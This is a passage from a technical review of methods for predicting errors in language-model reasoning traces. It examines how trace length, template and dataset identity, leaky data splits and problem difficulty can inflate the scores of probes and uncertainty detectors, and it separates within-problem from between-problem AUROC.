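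These results used a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is low for a reasoning model, so truncation could have affected them. Devic and colleagues did a second run with double the limit and more random sampling. OpenThinker2's average fell from 0.735 to 0.728 and Skywork-OR1's from 0.720 to 0.693, so most of the signal remained. On MMLU alone, however, Skywork-OR1 fell from 0.803 to 0.727.

### Adjusting for difficulty and for training

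If reasoning length predicted errors only because hard problems take longer, it would not predict them among equally difficult problems. Devic and colleagues tested this by giving OpenThinker2 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset whose problems a language model had rated for difficulty. Length still predicted errors better than chance at every difficulty level, including the hardest, so it provides information that the rating does not. But problems with the same rating still differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2, as Devic and colleagues partly concede when they suggest other measures of difficulty. Those differences could explain some of length's remaining predictive power.

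GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, has a bias related to answer length. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a positive or negative score depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. GRPO then divides the score by the number of tokens in the attempt. A wrong attempt with a score of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. The model can thus reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more, while correct answers earn more per token when they are short.

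A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each method. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the signal evidently doesn't require the bias. Both gains are much smaller than the difference of roughly 0.14 between Qwen2.5-Instruct and the best 32-billion-parameter models, so the experiment leaves most of that difference unexplained. Those larger models learned at least partly from traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and could have picked up its length patterns from them. Devic and colleagues raise this possibility for Skywork-OR1.

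A paper that reports only the mean lengths of wrong and correct traces does not show how well length predicts errors. In the same experiment, the GRPO model's wrong traces on TriviaQA averaged 2,846 characters and its correct ones 795, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio for the Dr. GRPO model was only 1.3, yet length predicted its errors better, with an AUROC of 0.683 against 0.643 for the GRPO model. A few very long wrong traces had raised the GRPO model's average. Its medians were fairly close, at 836 characters for wrong traces and 631 for correct ones.

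### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues explain the signal by what they call forking tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens and the text could have gone a very different way. For each model and dataset, they took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted their occurrences in each trace. For OpenThinker2, this count reached an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length in the same run. The median rank correlation between the count and length was well above 0.8. On this account, training leads the model to write more hesitations at high-entropy points, and these both lengthen the trace and indicate the model's uncertainty.

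The correlation could equally arise because a long trace contains more of almost any common token. When Devic and colleagues added forking tokens to their count one at a time, the AUROC rose until it roughly matched that of length. It would also rise if the count were simply becoming a better estimate of length. In another test they counted just six words and again did about as well as length, but one of the six was "or", which is at most a weak sign of doubt. They also report an average AUROC of 0.724 for a single token, but they picked the best of 50 tokens for each dataset by its AUROC on that dataset, which inflates the result in the same way as choosing the best layer for a probe. The natural control would be a count of 50 equally frequent tokens with low entropy.

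### Does reasoning training create the signal?

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. Althoubi disputes this. He tested eight models, counting Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each as two because he ran them with reasoning on and off. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples in total. The problems came from three open-ended mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten). The last column below shows the MATH-500 scores minus the losses that Althoubi reports.

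| Model | Reasoning | Mean tokens, MATH-500 | Length AUROC, MATH-500 | Length AUROC, other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 771 | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 6,105 | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 859 | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 5,251 | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 4,376 | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 5,155 | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 878 | 0.854 | 0.727 |
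| Qwen3-8B | off | 1,200 | 0.838 | 0.727 |

On MATH-500, the reasoning models averaged 0.872 and the others 0.878. Gemma-3-27B scored highest, though it wrote the shortest answers and, according to Althoubi, had no reasoning training. He had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and error, and he counts the prediction as failed. Switching reasoning on raised the two Qwen3 models' scores by only 0.030 and 0.011.

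Althoubi argues that how well length predicts error depends on the answer format, not the training. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on his open-ended mathematics sets and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. Most of Devic and colleagues' datasets were multiple choice, a format in which he argues response length barely varies, and their averages fall within his multiple-choice range.

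This is a good explanation for why his scores are higher than theirs, but it can't explain the change they measured, because they asked models with and without reasoning training the same questions in the same format. The change also appears on free-text questions. On TriviaQA, length scored 0.608 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and between 0.726 and 0.841 for the four large reasoning models. Althoubi's comparison is confounded by subject, which could matter as much as format. All his open-ended problems are mathematics, while his multiple-choice questions cover science and other academic subjects.

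The two sets of results are consistent if length can predict error only when it varies enough between responses. A solution to a mathematics problem can take three lines or three pages whether or not the model has had reasoning training. Replies to trivia questions are normally short unless the model has had that training. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct averaged 755 characters when right and 886 when wrong, while the reasoning-trained Skywork-OR1 averaged 2,666 and 4,601. Tests of detectors on mathematics therefore need a length baseline even for models without reasoning training.

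Lucky guesses also hold down scores on multiple choice. Althoubi works out the highest AUROC that any signal from the model's own output could reach if the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Let a be its accuracy and c the chance of a lucky guess. The share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the ceiling is

K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a.

The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew, which a perfect signal ranks above every error. The second term covers lucky guesses, which no signal can distinguish from unlucky ones. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, so K is 0.18 and the ceiling is 0.735. On MMLU-Pro the ceiling is at least 0.98 for every model, so guessing explains almost none of the shortfall there.

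### Other cues that are length in disguise

If long traces contain more of everything, a detector that counts anything in them is partly a length detector. Althoubi demonstrated this with hedging expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". Counting them gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with reasoning on. He then ranked the traces by hedging and by length, predicted the hedging rank from the length rank, and kept only the part left over, a step known as residualizing. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. He argues that length also explains why forking tokens work.

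Dividing the hedging count by length gave a less drastic result, 0.611, so a weak signal may remain. Residualizing can also mislead. For Gemma-3-12B it lowered the hedging score from 0.467 to 0.148, more likely because many of the model's short answers contain no hedging than because hedging strongly predicts correct answers. Those short answers tie on the hedging count, so after the subtraction only length separates them, with its sign reversed. Length alone scored 0.893 for this model, so reversed length would score about 0.11. Checking how many examples had the same value before residualizing can help catch this problem.

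Braun and colleagues controlled for length in another way, by sorting the answers from each model and dataset into ten bins by token count and computing the AUROC inside each bin. The AUROC for length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected, and the small remainder above chance came from differences in length within a bin. The AUROC for the number of distinct uncertainty words in a trace fell from 0.634 to 0.586 for Magistral, the model on which this measure did best, and from 0.559 to 0.521 for Gemma 4. More elaborate detectors also scored lower. TokUR, which runs the model five times and slightly perturbs its weights in four of the runs, fell from 0.696, just above length, to about 0.60.

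Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of length on a score, so Braun and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked Gemma 4 two dozen easy factual questions, such as what color snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty reasoning block. Then they filled the block with counting ("1, 2, 3...") at 100 lengths, up to 20,000 tokens, and kept the same answer after it. At each length they confirmed that the model would still have given that answer. The answer and its correctness never changed, so any systematic change in a detector's score came from the padding.

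Scores that add up over tokens rose steadily, while scores that average over tokens fell toward the value typical of counting. As a made-up example, suppose an answer of five tokens has a total surprise (negative log-probability) of 0.5, or 0.1 per token. Adding a thousand counting tokens at 0.001 each raises the total to 1.5 and cuts the average to about 0.0015. The answer now looks three times as risky by the total and far safer by the average, though the model is no more or less likely to be right. Dividing by length therefore doesn't make a detector independent of length. Two scores based on a single position changed less. The probability of the first token stayed nearly constant, and a measure taken from the hidden state at the end of the reasoning shifted a little and then leveled off.

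The experiment covers one model on easy questions, and real traces aren't filled with counting. It is still an easy and useful test for anyone building a detector, because a score that rises when the model counts to 20,000 will also rise on long traces that end in a correct answer.

### New benchmarks

Length's AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to his other four benchmarks. Of the four signals he compared this way, only length got worse for all eight models, and he calls it the least portable. That description is a little unfair, because a token count has no fitted weights that could overfit to MATH-500. About three quarters of the problems in the other four sets are multiple choice, where length does worse anyway, and the highest score in the study, 0.965, came from one of those sets, AMC.

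Pooling the four sets probably adds to the loss. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 16,100 tokens on AIME and got 72% right, but averaged only 9,500 on GPQA-Diamond and got 63% right. Many correct AIME traces must therefore be longer than many wrong GPQA traces, and each such pair lowers the pooled AUROC for length. A cutoff chosen on one benchmark, such as 10,000 tokens, will flag far too much or too little on another, even if length ranks the answers well within both. Ranking answers well also doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Althoubi weighted votes among repeated answers by length or by other confidence signals, none of them significantly beat a plain majority vote.

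### Length gaps within one problem

Much of the evidence so far compares traces from different problems, so difficulty may partly explain the link between length and error. Comparing repeated attempts at the same problem removes that explanation. Devic and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Hassid and colleagues that improves a model's reasoning by preferring its shorter traces. Because the method chooses among traces for the same question, it can only help if the shorter ones are right more often.

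Yi and colleagues built a training method on a similar idea. For each problem, they sampled eight attempts and took the length of the shortest correct one as the target. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, reduced for every token above or below the target. This shortened outputs by 50% to 80% while maintaining accuracy, so much of the original length was unnecessary for solving the problems. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model went from about 11,400 tokens per problem to 5,300, and its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 53.3%. The drop in length is too large to be noise between runs, but the gain in accuracy may be noise. It amounts to five more problems out of 30, with one attempt at each, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy on such small sets varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points.

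Whenever at least one of the eight attempts is correct, the length penalty pulls all eight, including the wrong ones, toward the same length. This could make length a weaker predictor of error, so a model's length baseline should be measured again after any training that rewards brevity.

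## Template and dataset identity

Many test sets come from templates, which are fixed question patterns with slots for different names or numbers. Models make far more errors on some templates than on others, so a detector that recognizes the template can score well without examining the answer. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) describes a medical benchmark built from templates. The tested models answered between 14% and 57% of questions correctly on the template "When should a {age} old child with {cond} return for follow-up?", and between 50% and 90% on one of the easiest templates.

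### The template lookup baseline

A lookup table measures how well template identity alone predicts errors. The researcher calculates each template's error rate on the training data and uses that rate as the score for every test item from the template. The lookup does not use the trace or the numbers in the slots.

Suppose template A supplies 500 traces, 10% of them wrong, and template B supplies 500, 50% of them wrong. Together they supply 300 wrong and 700 correct traces, which make 210,000 wrong–correct pairs. The lookup gives every A trace a score of 0.1 and every B trace a score of 0.5.

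| Wrong trace from | Correct trace from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (250) | A (450) | 112,500 | 1 | 112,500 |
| A (50) | B (250) | 12,500 | 0 | 0 |
| A (50) | A (450) | 22,500 | ½ | 11,250 |
| B (250) | B (250) | 62,500 | ½ | 31,250 |
| **All** | | **210,000** | | **155,000** |

The lookup's AUROC is 155,000/210,000, or 0.738, though it uses no information about individual answers. Within either template its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that separates these ties from comparisons between groups. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a fairly small training set is enough if it shows that B is harder than A.

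For more than two templates, the researcher sorts them from the lowest error rate to the highest. If template i has wᵢ wrong and cᵢ correct test traces, Lᵢ is the number of correct traces in all templates below it, and W and C are the totals, then

AUROC = Σ wᵢ × (Lᵢ + ½cᵢ) / (W × C).

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with two programming tasks. An AI agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs and 0.500 within each task. Because the failure rates came from the same 20 runs, 0.900 is the highest AUROC that a score based only on the task could reach on these runs, and it should not be read as an estimate for new runs.

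A detector that scores above this ceiling must be using something that varies within templates. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, applied the idea to programs that check AI-written statements against a patient's X-ray report and a cited reference text. They computed the highest AUROC that a program could reach without the report, so that any higher score had to come from reading it. This was necessary because a simple word-weighting baseline without access to the report scored 0.966, higher than every untuned language model and every public checker in the comparison. But the ceiling is of little use when there are very few traces per template. With one trace per template, every error rate is 0 or 1, so the ceiling is a perfect score.

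### Small and unseen templates

An error rate based on a handful of traces is unreliable. The standard remedy pulls it toward the overall error rate r:

score = (e + m × r) / (n + m),

where e is the number of errors among the template's n training traces, and m sets how strong the pull is. A template with two training traces, both wrong, has a raw error rate of 1. With r = 0.3 and m = 10, its score is a more believable 0.42.

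For a template with no training traces, the formula gives r, which is a safe default but gives every new template the same score. A better fallback is the error rate of a broader category, such as the dataset or topic, or a prediction from question length, option count and similar features.

The default can also distort cross-validation results. Suppose a researcher holds out template A, then template B. When A is held out, the training data contain only B, so every A trace gets a score of 0.5. When B is held out, every B trace gets 0.1. If the researcher pools these scores, every A trace ranks above every B trace and the AUROC is 0.262, far below chance, although the lookup had no information. A probe can have the same problem, because its offset b also follows the error rate of its training data. Computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids this.

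### Random and grouped splits

A random split assigns each trace to the training or test data independently, so nearly every template ends up in both. Hidden states reflect the wording of the question, and a probe with thousands of weights can learn which wordings tend to go with errors. It then recognizes the same wordings in the test data. This can happen even if the language model is untrained. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, a probe trained on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.625.

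A grouped split puts all traces from one template on the same side. If template B is in the test set, the probe can't have learned B's error rate during training. It may still predict errors from surface cues, such as a question's length or the number of steps it needs, if those cues were associated with errors in the training templates. The lookup table has no entries for the test templates, so the probe should be compared with a model fitted to question features instead.

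The choice of split can greatly change a detector's score. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on ScientistQA, where each question asks which of two scientists fits a description and several questions concern the same person. On questions about facts that Llama appeared to know, a small neural-network probe scored 0.904 with a random split. When all questions about one person were kept on the same side of the split, it scored 0.765 according to the paper's table and 0.730 according to its text. On the full question set, the probe's score fell from 0.808 to 0.626 in the table. Part of the drop could come from the evaluation procedure, since the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation and the random ones from single held-out sets. That seems unlikely to explain much, because Tong and colleagues' own detector went through the same change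 and fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. Their detector measures how the model's preference between two answers shifts when keywords are removed, and it compresses the hidden states to 80 numbers, which may leave less room for memorizing people.

Leakage can be smaller than this. In *Confidently Wrong*, which used 1,138 questions about 278 financial documents, a random split raised the AUROC by at most 0.03. The effect should be small when error rates differ little between groups or when each group has few examples.

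A leaky split can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, so the probe learned the wrong label for almost the same text. At one layer its accuracy was 0.244, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised the accuracy to 0.56.

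Each trace belongs to a problem, each problem to a template, and each template to a dataset, so a researcher has to choose which level to split the data by. If the detector will only be used on templates it was trained on, a split by problem gives a fair estimate of its performance, and the lookup table is the right baseline. If it will be used on new templates, the split has to hold out whole templates. To claim that the detector works on any kind of question, a researcher has to test it on held-out datasets.

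### When identity settles the label

The identity of the answer can also predict errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the catalog identifier of a cybersecurity technique or weakness from its description. They counted a response as wrong if it included an identifier that does not exist in the catalog. A classifier given only the identifiers in the response had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.944 for a probe on the hidden states.

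Whether an identifier exists doesn't depend on the question, so once a made-up identifier has appeared in the training data, every other response that contains it is also wrong. Li and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split, but the same identifiers recur across prompts. When they turned each identifier into a short statement about its existence, about 94% of the test statements had an exact copy in the training data. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how well the detectors would do on new identifiers. Part of the probe's score of 0.944 could therefore come from memorizing particular identifiers, and the identifier baseline would probably lose much of its advantage on a split with no identifiers shared between training and test data.

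### Dataset identity and the reasoning-type probes

Like a template, the dataset a question comes from can predict whether the model answers correctly. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) used a collection whose parts had accuracies from roughly 40% to over 80%, and warns that pooling such parts can reverse the ranking of two detectors. A detector that does better on every part can do worse on the pooled data if its scores don't reflect the differences in difficulty between the parts.

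In the extreme case, dataset and label coincide completely, as in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Sahoo and colleagues trained probes to predict the type of reasoning a question calls for, not whether the model's answer was wrong. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy, and the result passed a shuffled-label test. A second probe, trained to identify the dataset, was also 100% accurate.

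Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the hidden states on the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation had been "entirely driven by format confounds".

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the probe would have fallen to about chance even if Qwen3-14B had a perfect internal marker for deduction. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC-Challenge and every abductive one from αNLI, so dataset and reasoning type are the same variable. Subtracting what the dataset predicts makes the average hidden state nearly identical across the three datasets, and therefore across the three reasoning types. With no differences between the averages, a linear probe's first training step is zero, and no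 other weights would fit the training data better.

This design can't distinguish an explanation based on format from one based on reasoning. Format could easily be the true explanation, given how different the three datasets look, but the regression isn't evidence for it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that including the dataset may have removed genuine signal. They left a version that subtracts only option count and response length for future work.

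Their other tests don't settle the question either. The probe was still nearly perfect when they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, so option count isn't the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier using option count alone was 33.3% accurate, which is probably a mistake. Only αNLI has two options, so a rule that labels two-option questions abductive and four-option questions deductive would be right two times in three. They also shifted the hidden states from one reasoning type toward another while the model answered questions it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for shifts in random directions. The test used at most 15 questions, far too few to rule out a real effect.

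A better design would include at least two datasets for each reasoning type. Researchers could then train a probe on one deductive dataset and test it on the other, where the first dataset's vocabulary and layout would help little. A single dataset with several reasoning types in the same format would also work.

Error detectors rarely face such a complete overlap, because most datasets contain both wrong and correct answers. Out of 250 questions from each dataset, Qwen3-14B got 67 wrong on LogiQA, 22 on αNLI and 16 on ARC-Challenge. By the formula above, a dataset lookup would predict these errors with an AUROC of 0.69, so an error probe on the pooled questions would have to beat that score. Subtracting dataset identity from the hidden states would remove that advantage but keep the differences between wrong and correct answers within each dataset. It would also remove any genuine sign of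 error that was stronger on LogiQA.

### Planted errors in arithmetic templates

Goel and colleagues used each problem in both a clean and a corrupted form. Both versions share a template, so knowing the template is little help in telling a clean trace from a corrupted one. Twelve template functions generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. These problems gave 1,400 traces, 500 clean and 900 with a wrong intermediate result inserted. The wrong results were of five types: adding 1 to the correct value, using the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by 10, and taking a percentage from the wrong base.

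The probe that detected these insertions with an AUROC above 0.98 scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting wrong final answers. Goel and colleagues did not train a new probe on wrong final answers, so the hidden states may still contain information about them. The estimates are also probably noisy, because the four variants without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers that an inserted error could make wrong.

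Two further tests checked whether the high detection score came from memorization. In the first, Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem in the same fold, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.003. Each template function produced about 42 problems on average, so all twelve functions could still appear in both the training and test data. The result therefore doesn't rule out memorized templates, although Goel and colleagues concluded that it did. The slot values came from fixed lists, so a probe could learn which results are normal for a given template and flag the others. Holding out whole template functions would test this.

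In a second, more demanding test, Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and model. Some of this transfer could come from shared cues, since multiplying by 10 and mistaking hours for minutes can both produce unusually large numbers. But adding 1 hardly changes a number's size, and the probe still detected that error with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 when it was left out of training. This is the best evidence in the study that the probe responds to more than the look of a particular error.

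Goel and colleagues acknowledge that surface cues such as digits and units remain, and these cues appear to be strong. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe reached about 0.91 using the average of the hidden states at layer 0. These states are only the token embeddings, the fixed vectors assigned to each token before the model does any computation. Their average reflects which tokens are in the text and how often they appear, not whether the arithmetic is right. So token counts alone can produce most of the detection score on that model.

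They argue that the signal comes from computation, because a probe on the last token scored exactly 0.500 at layer 0 and improved by about 0.4 at layer 1. But the last token's embedding contains no information about earlier tokens. Attention can first copy information from the rest of the prompt to that position at layer 1, so a surface cue would also produce a jump there. The six signals they compared with the probe all came from token probabilities, and the best reached 0.694. A baseline built from the words and digits in the prompt would have been much harder to beat.

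### Transfer from bare sums to word problems

A detector trained on one format and tested on a very different one can't rely on remembered templates. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) ran such a test on Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave the model three-digit sums such as "327+471=" and trained several kinds of probe at the equals sign to predict whether the first digit of the model's answer would be correct. In the later layers, most of the probes were over 90% accurate on data where guessing would get 50%.

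Sun and colleagues then applied the probes trained on bare sums, without retraining, to word problems from GSM8K that needed only addition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had turned the original problems into templates, which the researchers filled with new numbers, and the probed model wrote each step of its solution as an equation. On these 685 steps, the transferred probes were about 85% accurate, nearly as good as probes trained on the word problems. Bare sums contain no stories, so the transferred probes could not have learned which story templates produce errors. The probes trained on the word problems may have been able to learn this, but it gave them little or no advantage.

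This is good evidence that some signal of arithmetic error transfers between formats. That signal could still reflect difficulty, because a sum that requires carrying is harder in either format. However, the error detectors were near chance at layer 5, where other probes could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly, and became accurate only in later layers. A detector that predicted difficulty directly from the digits should have worked in earlier layers, although a small probe trained on 560 sums might not learn the rules of carrying. A baseline given the two numbers and whether each column carries would be an easy way to test the difficulty explanation.

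The setting is also narrow. The probes were trained to check only the first digit, the model had to write each step in a fixed equation format, and most of the results come from one model with 2 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues report consistent results for subtraction and for a second model, Phi-3, but they did not test multiplication or division.

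## Problem difficulty and comparisons within one problem

Some problems are harder than others even when no two share a template, and a detector can score well by recognizing the hard ones. Kirin compares such a detector to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard and is often right without watching the student. These predictions are useful, for instance for choosing which questions to send to a stronger model. But if a model solves a problem on seven of ten attempts, a detector that responds only to difficulty gives all ten about the same score, so it can't pick out the three failures.

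As with trace length, comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. A pooled AUROC mixes these within-problem comparisons with comparisons between different problems, and simple arithmetic can separate the two.

### Splitting the pooled AUROC

AUROC is the average credit over all wrong–correct pairs. Suppose N₁ of the pairs come from a single problem each, and N₂ pairs combine attempts at two different problems. If "within" and "between" are the detector's average credits on the two kinds of pair, its total credit is N₁ × within + N₂ × between. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

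pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between,

where λ = N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. The identity is exact for any detector, and the groups can equally be templates or datasets.

In the earlier example with two templates, 85,000 of the 210,000 pairs come from the same template, so λ is 0.405. Three possible detectors would score as follows.

| What the detector uses | Within | Between | Pooled |
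|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.738 |
| Template and some evidence from the answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.779 |
| Some evidence from the answer only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |

The last row describes a detector whose evidence is assumed to work equally well within each template and between the two. This detector judges individual answers, but it scores far below a lookup table that doesn't use them.

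With many problems, pairs from the same problem contribute little to the pooled AUROC. If K problems have the same number of attempts each, λ is at most 1/K. It equals 1/K when all problems are equally hard, because each wrong attempt then shares its problem with one in K of the correct attempts, and it is smaller when difficulty varies, because wrong attempts are then concentrated on problems with few correct ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured this for five reasoning models on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond. On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. One of their scores, the gap between the model's most likely next token and its twentieth most likely, had an AUROC of 0.583 within questions, 0.801 between them and 0.799 pooled. Even a perfect ranking within every question would have raised the pooled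 figure by only about 0.004.

A question-only predictor gives every attempt at a problem the same score, just as the template lookup gives the same score to everything within a template. Its within-problem AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, however well it predicts difficulty. A within-problem AUROC reliably above 0.5 must come from something that differs between attempts, which could be a real sign of error but could also be length or wording.

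Many test sets have only one attempt per problem, so no pair comes from the same problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC equals the between score. Evidence about the attempt can still raise that score, but so can a good guess at difficulty, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which did.

### How far difficulty alone can go

Yigit Utku Bulut's *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, from September 2026, tests how much of the published evidence for error probes could be explained by problem difficulty. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, the model had made only one other attempt, so the score was either 0 or 1. The score still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in papers on hidden-state probes.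 On 64 GPQA-Diamond questions with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

These figures show that difficulty alone can produce scores like the published ones, but not that the published probes rely on it. The datasets differ, and this proxy uses graded answers to the same problem, which a detector wouldn't have for a new question.

The proxy ranks attempts at the same problem backwards because it leaves each attempt's own result out of the pass rate. If three of four attempts are correct, leaving out a correct one gives a pass rate of 2/3 and leaving out the wrong one gives 3/3, so the wrong attempt looks most likely to be correct. The proxy's within-problem AUROC is therefore always 0, regardless of the model. The right reference for "no information about the attempt" is still 0.5.

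### An early-token probe tested within problems

Bulut next reconstructed David's finding that a probe predicts success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. David had generated one trace per problem, so λ was zero and the original data couldn't separate the effect of a problem's difficulty from that of the individual attempt.

For the reconstruction, Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the text through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states, then trained probes on them with David's recipe. The pooled scores below come from eight attempts per problem. The within-problem scores come from all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong answers (5,632 attempts).

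| Tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The probe reproduced David's headline number almost exactly, but it could not distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one at the same problem. At four tokens, the 95% interval for its within-problem score runs from 0.466 to 0.527. Scoring each pooled attempt by the pass rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave 0.981, so far more information about difficulty was available than the probe captured. The 22 problems contained 94% of the failures in the collection, so Bulut left out few errors by concentrating on them.

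But the match with David's results holds only at the shortest prefix. David's probe stayed around 0.8 until past 100 tokens, while Bulut's had fallen to 0.586 by the sixteenth token. The two studies used different models and problems, and the public collection allowed about 32,000 tokens per attempt. David's 512-token limit may have caused unfinished traces to be counted as errors, which could have kept the score high for longer. Difficulty is now the most plausible explanation of David's four-token score, but no one has run a within-problem test on David's data, and the later scores remain less well explained.

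A probe trained on pooled data might also miss information about the attempt, because difficulty is the easiest way to predict its training labels. After seeing the main results, Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe, which makes difficulty much less useful for predicting the labels. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens, scored 0.556 after 32, and scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points.

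Bulut then fitted a separate probe to each of the 22 problems. Three of the probes had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after only four tokens. On two of these three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they hardly affected an average that weights problems by their number of failures. The probes can therefore predict some failures this early, but mostly rare ones on problems the model usually solves.

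### The pre-registered test

Bulut also ran an experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems, 17 of which Bulut reserved for a single final test. The baseline used the human difficulty rating, the topic, five simple counts from the problem text, and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the model's token probabilities and the movement of its hidden states over the first 512 tokens.

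The baseline had an AUROC of 0.828 for predicting whether an attempt would succeed. The early signals raised this to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 (95% interval −0.054 to +0.167). On a second target, whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the early signals lowered the score by 0.090 (interval −0.213 to +0.033).

This result doesn't rule out a gain from early signals. The main comparison used 33 attempts, and a gain at the top of the interval would raise the baseline's score from 0.83 to almost 1. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so no gain was possible. For Ministral, the early signals raised the score from 0.69 to 0.76. To show that a gain is negligible, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest gain that wouldn't matter, say 0.02, and then find an interval entirely below it. Bulut set no such margin and describes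 the outcome as a failure to detect a gain. The fifteen summaries also leave out much of the detail in the hidden states, and a probe on the full vectors might have done better.

The within-problem interval is much better evidence. Its upper end is 0.527, so any average effect is probably very small, at least for that probe and model on mathematics problems.

### Signals that survive within a problem

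Other studies have found detectors that do rank attempts at the same problem better than chance. Kirin's is the most relevant to early warnings. Its model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model, which applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. The model answered each of the 1,164 questions in the second logic set four times. On this set, a baseline with facts about the question did as well as Kirin's 48-token probe. But in 73 held-out pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe gave the correct answer the better score 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

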